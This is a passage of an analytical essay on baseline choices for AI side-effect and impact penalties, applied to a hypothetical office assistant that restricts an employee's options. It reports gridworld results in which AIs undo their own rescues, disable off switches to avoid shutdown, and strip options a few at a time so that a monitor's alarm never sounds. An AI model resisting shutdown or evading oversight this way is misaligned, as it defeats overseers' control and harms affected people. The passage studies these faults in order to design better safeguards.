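Suppose the two outcomes are the dish eaten and the dish kept, and each step of delay multiplies reachability by γ = 0.9. At the start, the diner can eat the dish in one step, so reachability is 0.9 for eating it and 1 for keeping it, since it is still there. If he eats it, he can no longer keep it, and the average loss is (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5. If the AI confiscates the dish, he can no longer eat it, and the loss is (0.9 + 0)/2 = 0.45. If the AI moves the dish so that eating it takes two steps, the loss is (0.9 − 0.81)/2 = 0.045.

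An AI no longer gains much by confiscating the dish, but it does better by keeping the dish permanently just out of reach than by letting the diner eat it. An office assistant could do well by the same standard if it left Owen's resignation letter in the outbox and asked him every morning whether he was sure. The inaction baseline gives the right answer for both the diner's options and the AI's, because the diner would also have eaten the dish if the AI had done nothing.

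### The vase experiment

A second gridworld showed a fault in the inaction baseline. Here the belt carries a vase, which breaks if it reaches the end. The AI earns 50 points for taking the vase off the belt and should then leave it alone for the rest of the 20 steps. An AI with no penalty did so and scored 0.98. The AI also did well under every penalty measured from the starting state, since the vase was intact at the start.

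With the inaction baseline, relative reachability and unreachability both scored 0 when they discounted for delay. The AI took the vase off the belt, collected the points, and put the vase back so that it broke. This is called offsetting, because the AI undoes the effect of its earlier action and so returns the world to the baseline, in which the vase would have broken.

The incentive is small but persistent. Suppose it would take three steps to put the vase back and let it break. With the experiment's discount factor of 0.99, any state with a broken vase is then reachable to degree 0.99³, or about 0.97, from the world with the rescued vase. If the vase is already broken, the figure can be 1. The AI therefore incurs a small penalty at every step while the vase survives, but gets its reward for the rescue only once. Because the AI loses no reward by moving, even this small penalty makes it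 worthwhile to put the vase back.

Undiscounted unreachability and undiscounted relative reachability avoided offsetting when they counted only losses. Without discounting, delay makes no difference, so the AI loses no access by rescuing the vase, because it can always break it later. If gains are also ignored, the rescue incurs no penalty and there is nothing to offset. The versions that counted gains as well as losses all produced offsetting, because the rescue gains access to states where the vase is intact. Attainable utility with discounting, counting only losses, avoided offsetting some of the time, and Krakovna and colleagues suspected that the training had not converged.

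These escapes would have serious drawbacks in a measure of freedom. A measure without discounting doesn't count any loss that eventually ends, so an assistant could lock Owen in the small room for an afternoon without penalty. Undiscounted relative reachability also failed a test in which someone is about to turn the AI off before it reaches its goal. When the measure used the inaction baseline and counted only losses, the AI disabled its off switch, because staying on took away none of its options. If the measure had tracked people's options, disabling the switch would have counted against the AI, because they could no longer stop it.

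Turner and colleagues reproduced offsetting with attainable utility and the inaction baseline, using 30 randomly generated reward functions to measure the AI's options. When the baseline was the starting state, the AI left the rescued vase alone. Of the two problems, the starting-state baseline caused only interference in their tests and the inaction baseline caused only offsetting, although both used the same measure of deviation.

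Krakovna now blames the vase result partly on the reward. She said on AXRP that in the first version of the world, the AI repeatedly pushed the vase on and off the belt to collect the points, until she changed the layout so that it could not catch up with the vase. Rewarding the AI for every moment the vase is intact would remove the incentive to break it.

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, see three problems with using reward to prevent offsetting. A reward high enough to do so might also make the AI ignore other harm that comes with the finished task. Many tasks have no single point of completion. And an AI that keeps receiving reward as long as its work stays done has a reason to resist being shut down. AXRP host Daniel Filan added that the designers of an AI that cured cancer would have to list in the reward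 everything good that people do with their longer lives. Krakovna agreed that this would be difficult.

### Taking freedom back

Suppose on Monday the assistant gives Owen's badge access to the roof terrace because he asked for somewhere quiet to work. It records the request as fulfilled and cancels the access at midnight. Owen would never have had access without the assistant, so on Tuesday he is no worse off than he would be under the inaction baseline.

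The assistant has a reason to lock the terrace again if gains count as deviations, as they usually do with attainable utility, because locking it reduces the penalty. It has no such reason if only Owen's losses count, but an evaluator using the inaction baseline still wouldn't object if it locked the terrace for some other reason, or for none.

That seems to conflict with the but-for test. Owen could use the terrace on Tuesday if the assistant had not cancelled his permission, and for Kramer that is enough to make him unfree to use it. A landlord who changed the locks could not excuse himself by pointing out that the tenant would have had no flat without him. But a rule against all offsetting would also be wrong, because people sometimes want an AI to undo what it has done, as when a robot, on its way out, closes a door it opened.

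The problem gets worse with time. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) warn that an AI which reverses changes it made long ago may do severe harm, because other people may have made decisions that depend on those changes. Suppose Owen keeps the terrace for six months and gives up his regular table at the café, and somebody else takes it. When the assistant locks the terrace, he has neither. Without the assistant he would still have the table, so the inaction baseline now counts that loss. It still doesn't count the loss of the terrace, which is what he is complaining about.

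### Never switched on, or switched on and idle

"If the AI had done nothing" can mean two things. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) takes it to mean that the AI was never successfully switched on. In the paper's example, the starting signal travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. The baseline is the world as it would probably be if the gas had blocked the signal. The 2018 experiments use the other reading, in which the AI is running but takes the no-op at every step.

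Lindner and colleagues note that the two readings differ because an AI can influence its surroundings just by being present. Armstrong and Levinstein try to remove that influence by sealing the AI in a box, so that people outside cannot tell whether it is active. The influence is absent from the gridworlds, where the diner would eat his sushi at the same moment with or without a robot in the room. But nobody can hide an office assistant from the people who use it, and they make plans around it.

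Suppose that before the assistant came, a receptionist kept the room book and anyone could ring her. On the day it went live, the management gave her other work and fitted the badge locks, which only the assistant can program. We can compare three situations for Owen on Thursday at three:

- If nobody had ever switched the assistant on, he could have had the large room, the small room, the café or his desk.
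- If the assistant were running but idle, no badge would open either room, and he would have the café or his desk.
- As things are, Marta has the large room, and he can choose among the other three places.

Owen's individual power is 2 bits in the world where the assistant was never switched on, 1 bit in the world where it sat idle, and about 1.58 bits in the actual world. The assistant has therefore reduced his power by about 0.42 bits compared with the first world and increased it by about 0.58 bits compared with the second. Both figures are correct, and they differ only because people let an alternative lapse when they had the assistant to rely on.

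The idle reading therefore makes the actual world look better as people become more dependent on the assistant, because each alternative they give up makes the idle world worse. A supplier could get a good result by making sure that nobody kept a room book. On the other reading, the assistant is counted as responsible for the receptionist's departure, although management moved her.

The gap between the readings also depends on how people would have reacted. If the assistant had been idle from its first day, it would soon have annoyed everyone, and the management would probably have sent the receptionist back to her desk. The idle world would then have resembled the one without an assistant. The calculation above leaves out this reaction, as do Yang and colleagues in their work on bystanders, where simulated people keep the same habits whatever the assistant does. They mention that real people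 may adapt and leave the matter to later research.

People would also react to an AI that failed to start. Armstrong and Levinstein say in a footnote that if the gas blocked the signal to start the AI, humans would likely just try again. An office whose assistant never worked would presumably buy another one, so an evaluator who accounts for this reaction ends up comparing the assistant with a rival product.

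An evaluator needs to know which reading the evidence bears on. Switching the assistant off for a day would show how the office copes while everyone still relies on the assistant. This is close to the idle reading, though any bookings the assistant had already made would still stand. To learn about a world that never had an assistant, the evaluator would do better to look at similar offices that never installed one and still have a receptionist.

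"Nothing" can also be defined in other ways. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes Kosoy's 2021 proposal to compare an AI with one that always hands the decision back to the human. In the office, that assistant would answer every request by asking Marta to make the booking herself.

Yang and colleagues use the label "no assistance" for an assistant that acts at random, and this choice affects whether the trained assistant counts as disempowering someone. In one of their simulated layouts, a bystander starts out trapped in a corner behind a box. The trained assistant doesn't move the box, because that would not help its own user. A random assistant would sometimes move it by chance, so by comparison the trained one has disempowered the bystander, which Yang and colleagues describe as disempowerment by omission. Against the inaction baseline, the trained assistant has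 taken nothing away, since the bystander would have been stuck anyway. Yang and colleagues have good reason to care about the trapped bystander, but a comparison with random help shows only that the assistant failed to free him, not that it trapped him.

Later researchers have often avoided both original baselines when training AI systems. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) considers the starting state and inaction from the start, finds the known faults in both, and measures from the AI's latest step instead.

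### When chance plays a part

The formula for the inaction baseline refers to the single state the world would have reached if the AI had done nothing. If chance is involved, there may be many such states. Wainwright and Eckersley met this problem in SafeLife, a set of test worlds built on Conway's Game of Life. Each cell of a grid is alive or dead, and at every step it survives, dies or comes to life depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. Some levels also contain spawners, cells that create new life at random. Even without spawners the patterns can be chaotic, so that a tiny difference at the start grows into a large one. Slight uncertainty about the starting state then leaves very different inaction states possible.

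Wainwright and Eckersley use the whole distribution of states that occur without the AI as the baseline. They let a level run without the AI and collect 1,000 successive states, then collect another 1,000 after a run with the AI. For each set, they calculate how often each type of cell occupies each square. They compare the results using earth mover's distance, which measures how much material must be moved, and how far, to turn one arrangement into the other. Because of sampling noise, two runs without the AI still differ in levels with random cells, by roughly 10% of the average number of such cells. The noise shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so reducing it to 1% would take about 100,000 states.

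Comparing with a single inaction state would be far worse. Lindner and colleagues explain that in a chaotic world almost any action leads to a state unlike the baseline, so a strong penalty stops the AI from acting at all. A penalty weak enough to let the AI act may no longer prevent real damage.

Armstrong and Levinstein give the example of an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. He has apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. The breakfast changed the result, but they don't think it should count as a high impact, since any number of trifles could have done the same. They propose to compare what one could have predicted in advance:

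$$R = \max_{w}\,\big|P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X)\big|$$

X means the AI was switched on, and ¬X means it was not. $V_w$ describes a possible world w by a long list of broad features, such as the air pressure in Dhaka or closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. The penalty R is the largest difference the AI makes to the probability of any such description.

For a question about freedom, the features can be a person's options. If the sales team would have taken the large room with probability 0.7, Owen would have had a 0.3 chance of getting it without the assistant and has none with it. The booking has therefore taken away 0.3 of an option, which fits Schmidt's practice of weighting options by their probability. But the evaluator needs a way to estimate the 0.3. SafeLife's method takes its samples from one long run, on the assumption that the run will pass through the typical states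 in their usual proportions. That is plausible for patterns of cells that soon settle or repeat. One person's career doesn't show the other careers she might have had, so the evaluator would need records from many similar people.

Krakovna and colleagues argue in the 2020 paper that averages are the wrong comparison. In their example, an AI is in a room with a vase, and there is a 10% chance that a person will walk in and knock it over. The AI should leave the person alone in those cases and should not break the vase in the other 90%. Suppose instead that it stops the person every time and breaks the vase itself 10% of the time. The vase is then exactly as likely to break as it would have been without the AI, even though the AI has wrongly stopped the person and wrongly broken the vase.

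Suppose that without an AI assistant, bad luck would have shut one employee in ten out of the meeting rooms. An assistant that instead shuts out one in ten at random leaves everyone's chances unchanged. But some of those it shuts out would otherwise have got in, and they can truthfully say that the assistant made them unfree to use the rooms.

To catch such cases, Krakovna and colleagues would compare each actual run with a baseline run in which chance events turn out the same way. This is possible in a simulation because all the chance events come from a single number, the random seed, which can be reused. The real world has no such seed, and Krakovna said on the AXRP podcast that the solution was not very satisfying.

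A record can sometimes partly take its place. If the booking system logs refused requests, and the log includes one from the sales team for the large room five minutes after the assistant took it, the room would have been unavailable to Owen anyway, and the 0.3 chance he seemed to have on Wednesday was no use to him. If the log contains no such request, the evaluator should be more careful, because the sales team may have seen on the calendar that the room was taken and not bothered to ask.

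## Comparing one action at a time

The inaction baseline gives an AI a reason to undo its own work, because the penalty lasts as long as the world differs from the one in which the AI did nothing. That was why the simulated AI broke a vase it had just rescued. To remove this incentive, Turner and colleagues proposed penalizing the AI for each change only once, when it makes the change. They called this the stepwise inaction baseline.

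### What the latest action changed

The comparison state is now

$$s'_t = s_t^{(t-1)}$$

The baseline is the state the world would have reached at step t if the AI had acted as it did for the first t − 1 steps and then done nothing. The AI's earlier actions are the same in the baseline and in what actually happened, so only its latest action can make a difference.

When the AI lifts the vase off the belt, it is penalized for the difference between lifting it and leaving it there. After that it stands still, which is the same as the no-op, so it receives no further penalty however long the vase survives. Putting the vase back would be a new change, which could only add to the total penalty. In gridworld experiments, Krakovna and colleagues found that with this baseline the AI behaved well in both the vase and sushi worlds under every measure they tried.

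The stepwise baseline also counts Owen's loss of the roof terrace, as the but-for test requires, whereas the inaction baseline missed it. Owen would still have had the terrace on Tuesday if the assistant had done nothing at midnight instead of locking it. If he has given up his café table in the meantime, both sides of the comparison already reflect that change. Turner and colleagues wanted a baseline that would allow for such reactions by other people.

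### Delayed effects and inaction rollouts

In its simplest form, the stepwise baseline misses any effect that takes more than one step to appear. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an AI that puts a vase on a conveyor belt. One step later the vase is still intact, so there is no damage to penalise. When the vase later breaks, it would have broken even if the AI had done nothing at that step, so the AI isn't penalised then either.

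On Friday, an office assistant could do the same to Owen by setting his badge to expire on Monday. The badge still works on Friday, and on Monday it expires whether or not the assistant does anything.

The usual remedy is an inaction rollout, a prediction of what would happen if the AI did nothing from now on. The evaluator makes one prediction from the actual state and another from the baseline state, then compares them. In the first, Owen's badge stops working on Monday. In the second, the badge still works because the assistant never set the expiry date.

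Turner and colleagues compared the two predictions at a single later moment, nine steps ahead in their experiments, which misses anything that happens afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues instead averaged over all later steps, giving less weight to distant ones:

$$RV_x(s_t) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\, V_x\big(s_{t+k}^{(t)}\big)$$

V_x is the value of a state for some purpose x, such as how easily one can reach a certain room from it. The states in the sum are those that follow if the AI stays idle. Suppose Owen's access has a value of 1 until the badge expires three steps later and 0 from then on, and γ is 0.9. The expiry then counts as a loss of 0.9³, or about 0.73. Comparing the predictions only at the second step would give a loss of zero.

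We could also find this loss by attaching a date to each of Owen's options, since on Friday he has already lost the freedom to use the room on Monday. But the evaluator would still have to predict what will happen on Monday to know that.

An example by Turner and colleagues shows how much a one-step comparison can miss. An AI will be shut down unless it disables its off switch within two steps, and the penalty measures how much longer it could stay on. If it disables the switch at the first step, a one-step comparison gives a penalty of only 1, because the AI could have waited and disabled the switch at the second step. Comparing with an actual shutdown gives a penalty of 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With their usual value of 0.996, that is 250.

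### What the AI does afterwards

An idle rollout can also exaggerate an action's effects. Lindner and colleagues point out that if an AI jumps and we predict what follows by assuming it does nothing, it never prepares to land. Similarly, an assistant that locks a room to clean it, planning to unlock it an hour later, would appear to have locked it permanently. They suggest predicting what the AI would really do next, for example by letting it follow its current policy.

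*Counterfactual Quotient Models* (2026) defines the effect of an action roughly by comparing two cases that differ only in the first action and then follow the same fixed policy. Events that the action makes more likely count as positive, and events that it makes less likely count as negative.

This works for the cleaning, but it would understate the harm done by an assistant whose policy is to lock any room it finds open. If that assistant took the no-op at ten o'clock, it would lock the room at one minute past, so by this calculation Owen loses only one minute of access when it locks the room at ten. Later steps add nothing because the room is already locked, and the total for the whole day is one minute. An idle rollout gives the right answer here. An evaluator who doesn't know which kind of assistant she is dealing with could calculate the loss both ways.

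The no-op may be a poor baseline. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an AI driving a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment would cause a crash. Compared with a crash, spilling coffee in the car would incur no penalty. Similarly, suppose every door in an office locks unless the assistant sends a signal each minute. An idle assistant would shut everyone out, so deliberately locking Owen's room would also incur no penalty.

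### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise baseline as part of attainable utility preservation, a method that penalises an AI for changing how well it could pursue a range of other goals. The penalty for taking action a in state s is

$$\text{Penalty}(s,a)=\sum_i \big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

Each i is a reward function, which stands for a goal the AI might have had. Q_i(s,a) is the total reward, discounted for delay, that the AI could collect for that goal by taking action a in state s and then acting as well as possible. The symbol ∅ stands for the no-op. The designer divides the penalty by the sum of the Q_i(s,∅) so that the result does not depend on the units of reward. A factor λ then sets how heavily the scaled penalty counts against the task reward.

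Turner and colleagues generated the other goals at random, and as few as five were enough to prevent the side effects in their small worlds. They take this as support for the idea that actions that affect the ability to pursue one goal tend to affect the ability to pursue others. For instance, a robot that breaks expensive factory equipment makes it harder to pursue many goals, including the one its designers should have given it.

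The penalty counts gains as well as losses, because an AI penalized only for losses can resist being shut down without penalty. When the researchers changed one feature of the method at a time, the version that counted only losses disabled its off switch. The version without rollouts did too, for the reason given above. Of the versions tested, only the one with the stepwise baseline, rollouts and a penalty for gains passed all five tests. These covered disabling the off switch, harming a person, pushing a box into a corner, offsetting and interference.

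Those worlds had a few dozen states. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied the method to SafeLife, whose levels can have billions of states. The penalty used a single extra goal, which a neural network derived from what the AI saw while exploring at random. In levels where new cells appear by chance, the AI caused 39% as many side effects as an AI trained without the penalty and earned 111% as much reward. In a task that involved removing cells, it caused only about a quarter fewer side effects.

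Other researchers have since adapted the comparison for different systems. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) uses it to control language-model agents by comparing how several weaker overseers score a proposed action and a cautious default. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) makes a version of the penalty one of five ranked objectives for an AI that should accept correction. Its "inaction" leaves the world exactly as it is, so the comparison is in effect with the moment before the action. Any change another person made in that moment would count against the AI, so the fault of the pre-deployment baseline could return on a small scale.

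*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes that attainable utility preservation protects the AI's own options. A judgement about freedom therefore has to be based on the affected person's options instead.

### When an AI should undo what it did

The stepwise baseline removes every incentive to offset, including the useful ones. In an example from the 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues, an AI has to open the front door of a house to go to the shops. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside.

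With rollouts, the AI is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, because an idle AI would leave the door open. Once it is outside, the vase will break unless the AI acts. Walking away adds no penalty, and closing the door doesn't cancel the earlier one, so the AI has no reason to close it. If gains count as changes, the AI may even be penalized for saving the vase. With the inaction baseline, the outcome is compared with a house whose door stayed shut, so the AI has a reason to close the door.

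*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, writing as Vika, 2020) describes this as a choice between penalising delayed effects properly and preventing bad offsetting. Krakovna and her colleagues prefer the inaction baseline, and would use the task's reward to stop the AI from undoing the task. If that is impractical, she suggests restarting the inaction baseline whenever the AI earns a reward. But an office assistant that completes a request every few minutes would then get a new baseline each time, which would already include most of the restrictions it had imposed earlier.

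Lindner and colleagues accept neither baseline as a solution. They say an AI should undo changes that were only a means to its task, such as the open door, but not changes that follow from completing it, such as the vase being safe. To tell these apart, they suggest drawing a causal graph, a diagram of what causes what, and protecting whatever lies directly downstream of the goal. This requires a task with a definite goal, and they leave open how to extend it to tasks that give reward bit by bit.

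The distinction is useful to a designer, but it doesn't settle complaints about freedom. Marta asked for a room, and Owen's exclusion follows from her getting it, so the assistant should leave the booking in place under the designer's rule. Owen may still be right that the booking made him unfree to use the room.

### Armstrong's time-inconsistency argument

*Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline* (Armstrong, 2020) describes another odd incentive. Armstrong calls an agent time-inconsistent if it would give up reward now to restrict its own later choices. In his example, a robot earns a reward the first time it stands on a blue button, and its penalty depends on how quickly it could reach a red button that it has no incentive to press.

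The direct route to the blue button takes eight steps and passes within three squares of the red one. The robot could avoid most of the penalty by taking a 46-step detour, but its reward would come much later. Armstrong gives it a third option, making itself unable to move south for a number of turns. It is penalized once for putting the red button further out of reach. It can then walk straight to the blue button without further penalty, because passing near the red button no longer lets it reach that button sooner. The robot would never have gone south anyway, and it gives up those moves only because they count in the calculation of the penalty.

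The post's title mentions the inaction and initial state baselines, but the worked example uses the stepwise baseline. Armstrong then extends the argument to the other two, so changing the baseline doesn't help. In a follow-up that month, he traced the problem to the measure, which depends on the best the AI could do with its available moves.

If an AI's penalty depends on Owen's options instead, it has no such reason to restrict its own actions, but it may have a reason to restrict his options. Suppose there are four rooms along a corridor, and the assistant needs each of them for an hour three times during the week. With the stepwise baseline and idle rollouts, each lock counts as the permanent loss of one room, so the twelve locks add up to a penalty of 12. If the assistant closes the whole corridor on Monday morning, the penalty is 4. It can then lock and unlock the rooms without further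 penalty, since Owen can't get to them.

The inaction baseline gives the opposite ranking if we count hour by hour. The twelve separate locks take 12 room-hours from Owen, whereas closing the corridor for a 40-hour week takes 160.

### The locked door

A simpler case shows what we overlook about freedom when we use the stepwise baseline. An AI controls the doors in a building. At step 1, it locks one that Owen needs. At step 2, he asks it to open the door, and it declines.

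If Owen had four options before, the lock removes one of them at step 1. At step 2, the baseline is the world in which the AI locked the door and then did nothing. The door is locked in that world too, so the refusal counts as removing no options. The same is true of every later refusal, however many times Owen asks.

This matters because the first charge doesn't always give us the information we need. The AI may have had a good reason to lock the door at ten o'clock, such as a ten-minute test of the fire doors. Someone who reviewed its actions one by one would find a justified lock, followed by refusals that left Owen no less free than he already was. They would miss that he was still shut out at noon.

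*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* reports experiments on a similar case. In its simulated worlds, a person is trapped in a large water vat, and the AI can smash the vat to free them. An AI trained with a reward for its own task and a penalty for side effects rescued the person in at most 0.3% of episodes. In one layout, an AI without the penalty rescued the person 98.7% of the time, but only because the vat stood in its way.

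The AI in that experiment had not trapped anyone, so it would be wrong to say it made the person unfree, whatever we think of its failure to help. But the stepwise baseline would also give zero if the AI had put the person in the vat one step earlier. It shows whether the latest action took something away, but not whether the AI is responsible for the person's current situation. On Kramer's definition, Owen is still unfree at noon because the AI's earlier act prevents him from going through the door.

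### Fifty options, two at a time

An AI can also remove many of a person's options a few at a time. Suppose a person has 50 options and the AI removes two at each of 20 steps. A supervisor's alarm that sounds only when a single step removes three or more will never sound, even though the person ends up with ten options.

Each step looks small because the baseline includes all the earlier losses. A lower threshold would catch this AI, but the AI could then remove one option at a time, and the alarm would also sound for many harmless actions. Measuring losses as a proportion helps only a little. The first step removes 4% of the person's remaining options and the last removes about 17%, so an alarm set at anything over 10% would first sound at step 17, when 34 options are gone.

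The obvious reply is to add up the steps. Twenty losses of two make 40, and an alarm set at a total of 30 would sound at step 15. If nothing else is changing, the sum is exact, because each step begins where the last one ended:

$$(50-48)+(48-46)+\dots+(12-10)=50-10=40$$

When restrictions are temporary, the sum can overstate how much Owen has lost. If the assistant books one room every day and releases it every evening, and only losses count, the total after 200 days is 200, even though Owen has never been short of more than one room at a time. Subtracting one whenever the assistant gives an option back would correct the total, but the assistant could then cancel an old loss by offering something Owen doesn't want.

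The sum can also be too low when other people act. If a room has two doors and the assistant locks one, Owen can still use the other, so he keeps access to the room. If a caretaker later locks the second door for his own reasons, Owen loses access, but not through the assistant's latest action. The assistant's steps therefore add up to zero loss, even though the first door would still be open if the assistant had done nothing from the start. A rollout at the first step would reveal the loss only if the evaluator could predict that the caretaker would lock the second door.

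### Keeping a record

Instead of adding up separate charges, the evaluator can keep a record of what the AI has restricted and measure each new restriction together with the earlier ones. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* proves a useful result about a charge of this kind. If E is the total exposure to risk so far and Φ is a function that sets the price of a total, an action that adds ΔE costs

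$$\Phi(E+\Delta E)-\Phi(E)$$

The intermediate terms cancel, so an agent pays the same for a given total whether it takes one large action or many small ones.

We can apply this to the 50 options by letting E be the number removed and setting Φ(E) = E². Removing the first two options then adds 4 to Φ, and removing the last two adds 40² − 38² = 156. The total is 1,600, the same as for removing all 40 at once. An alarm that sounds when a single step adds more than 100 would go off at step 14, after 28 losses. The choice of a square is arbitrary, but any function that rises more and more steeply will give later losses more weight.

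The proof holds only within one account. If two assistants share the work and each removes 20 options in ten steps, neither gets a penalty above 76 for any step, and the alarm doesn't go off. The same could happen if one assistant started a new session halfway through. The paper therefore recommends rules that combine the accounts of systems under common control. To judge whether someone has been made unfree, it would make sense to keep one account for each person affected, recording what every assistant in the office has done to that person.

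A record also helps with the locked door. The lock stays on the record until the AI opens the door, so the evaluator can see at noon that Owen is still shut out and why. She must also note changes that the AI didn't cause. For example, if builders demolish the room behind the door, the AI is not responsible for the loss of the room from then on. Tracking such changes is much the same work as using the inaction baseline, and it requires the same estimates of what would have happened otherwise.

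She also depends on the records the supplier has kept. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026), which is about tracing an AI agent's decision back to its separate steps, observes that the provider's record determines which effects anyone can estimate. If the log showed only the final bookings, she could not tell that the assistant had locked the corridor that morning and reopened it before lunch.

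### Adding a duty to undo

One could keep the baseline and require the AI to reverse its restrictions once they have served their purpose. An AI that refused to unlock the door after the fire test would then violate this requirement, even though its refusal adds no penalty under the stepwise calculation.

The rule needs a record as well, since the AI has to know which restrictions are its own. It also needs some way to decide when a restriction has served its purpose. That is easy with the fire test and harder with Marta's booking, which the assistant should presumably not cancel just because Owen would like the room. And some things can't be undone. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts an AI agent's actions into four classes:

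- Some change nothing outside the agent, so there is nothing to undo.
- Some have an exact inverse, usually a cheap one.
- Some have no exact inverse, but the agent can compensate for them at a cost it can no longer avoid.
- Some allow neither reversal nor compensation.

Unlocking a door exactly reverses locking it, but it doesn't give Owen back the two hours he spent locked out. If the assistant has told his client that the meeting is off, it can send an apology and a new invitation, but the client may already have signed with someone else. Even if the assistant did everything that a duty to undo its actions could require, Owen would still have missed that meeting because of it, so the evaluator should keep the loss on record.

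## Comparing with another system or person in the same role

An inaction baseline makes sense only if an idle AI does no harm. A cleaning robot can stop in the middle of the floor without hurting anyone. But if an AI driving a car did nothing, the car would crash, and almost any driving looks harmless compared with that.

Lindner and colleagues argue that a baseline should represent a safe policy, and that inaction isn't always safe. When an AI drives a car, the stepwise baseline does worst, because the car is already moving whenever the comparison begins. Inaction from the start can fail too, such as when the AI takes over from a human driver on a highway. They suggest using a policy that experts have designed and know to be safe, but warn that designing one takes time and isn't always feasible. Krakovna and colleagues would compare the driving AI with one that follows the road, but they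 find it hard to define such a default without referring to a particular task.

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a dispute that depends on the choice of baseline. A self-driving car detects a stationary car eight seconds ahead and steers into the safety fence, injuring its driver, Bob. Had it done nothing, the collision would have injured him much more severely, so the manufacturer can say that the car protected him. Bob compares it with a car that would have alerted him, and claims he could then have swerved around the obstacle unhurt. The manufacturer assumes that drivers need ten seconds to react, so it designed the system to choose only between doing nothing and hitting the fence in such cases.

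Beckers and colleagues don't try to settle who is right, but they take an uninjured Bob as the standard and find that the car harmed him even if we consider only the two choices the manufacturer programmed. The manufacturer can still argue that the harm was justified because doing nothing would have been worse. Bob's stronger complaint is that the car could have spared him any injury by alerting him. We have to imagine a different system in the same car to assess that complaint.

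### Reference policies

If π_ref is the policy of the system or person that takes the AI's place, the reference-policy baseline is

$$s'_t = s_t^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$$

The baseline here is the state the world would have reached at step t if a reference policy, π_ref, had chosen every action since the start. Inaction is the special case in which π_ref always chooses the no-op. An evaluator can also have the reference policy replace the AI for the latest step only, but the baseline then includes any restrictions the AI imposed earlier, as it does with stepwise inaction.

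Researchers in other fields use similar comparisons. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) would measure the harm of a medicine against a placebo and the harm of a negligent medical decision against standard clinical policy. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) is about reward hacking, in which an AI scores well on the reward its designers wrote but does badly at what they wanted. It counts an AI's behaviour as reward hacking if the result is worse, by the designers' true standard, than the result of a base policy such as typical human driving.

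The candidates can give very different verdicts on the same conduct. Suppose we leave the sales team aside and ask how likely Owen would have been to get the large room if something or someone else had handled Marta's request:

| Reference policy | What it would have done | Owen's chance of the large room | Loss compared with the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assistant | Booked the large room, the small room or nothing, with equal probability | 2/3 | 2/3 |
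| Last year's model | Booked the largest free room, as the new model did | 0 | 0 |
| Receptionist | Noticed Owen's client on the calendar nine times in ten and given Marta the small room | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Best rival service | Checked the calendar every time and given Marta the small room | 1 | 1 |

A random assistant is easy to define and simulate, but its behaviour depends on the list of actions it chooses from. If we add "lock the whole corridor" to the list, the random assistant will sometimes do that, which lowers Owen's chance under the reference. The real assistant then looks better because it has been given a dangerous power, even if it behaves as before.

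Comparing a model with last year's version is a good way to find out what an update changed, since the supplier can run both on the same requests. The comparison can't reveal a fault that both versions share. If the supplier compares each new version only with the previous one, it can also miss a series of small losses, such as fifty options removed two at a time.

People who complain that a machine has replaced someone are probably comparing it with the person who held the job, such as an office receptionist. If the office would have kept her had it not installed an AI assistant, this comparison is the same as the "never switched on" reading of inaction. The evaluator still has to decide how much work to imagine her doing. If she handled twenty requests a day and the assistant handles two thousand, her old records don't show how she would have handled the assistant's workload.

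The best rival is an unstable baseline for measuring what happened to Owen, though it is the natural comparison for someone deciding what to buy. If a company releases a better booking service on Tuesday, the loss attributed to the assistant goes up by Thursday, although nothing in Owen's office has changed.

Researchers also disagree about what the reference is for. Lindner and colleagues want it to be safe. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) want it to represent what happens by default, even if that is bad, because they use it to filter out events the AI did not cause. They leave open how to choose the reference. Judging whether an AI has made someone unfree requires this kind of filter, because if the reference is instead a model of good service, a shortfall may mean only that the AI failed to help.

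### The bystander experiments

Yang and colleagues use a reference policy to define when an assistant disempowers a bystander. In the paper, which they first posted in November 2025 under the title *When Empowerment Disempowers*, an assistant tries to help one person, the user, while a bystander shares the same space. The bystander's loss is

$$D_B = J_B^E(\pi_A^{\text{ref}}) - J_B^E(\pi_A)$$

Here π_A is the trained assistant's policy, and J is the bystander's effective empowerment, meaning how much his actions influence what happens next. This influence is added up over time, with later steps discounted, and averaged over starting states. If D_B is positive, the bystander has less influence with the trained assistant than he would with the reference.

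They also prove a theorem about how such losses build up. It concerns local tradeoffs, actions that help the user at the bystander's expense. Each costs the bystander at least δ_B in future empowerment, compared with leaving matters to the reference policy from then on. The theorem counts how much more often the trained assistant chooses them than the reference would:

$$\eta = \sum_s d_{\pi_A}(s)\,\big[\pi_A(\mathcal{H}\mid s)-\pi_A^{\text{ref}}(\mathcal{H}\mid s)\big]_+$$

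H is the set of tradeoff actions in state s, and d is the discounted frequency with which the trained assistant reaches that state. The plus sign means only an excess over the reference counts. The proof divides the bystander's total loss into a part due to these extra choices, which is at least η × δ_B, and a part due to everything else. If η is 3 and δ_B is 0.5, the first part is at least 1.5, so the bystander is disempowered unless the rest of the assistant's behaviour makes up for it. An assistant that harmed bystanders exactly as often as the reference in every state would have an η of zero.

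The experiments take place in gridworlds with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each earn a reward for reaching a goal. They are not competing, and in the main examples both can stand on the goal square at once. Yang and colleagues varied what the assistant could do:

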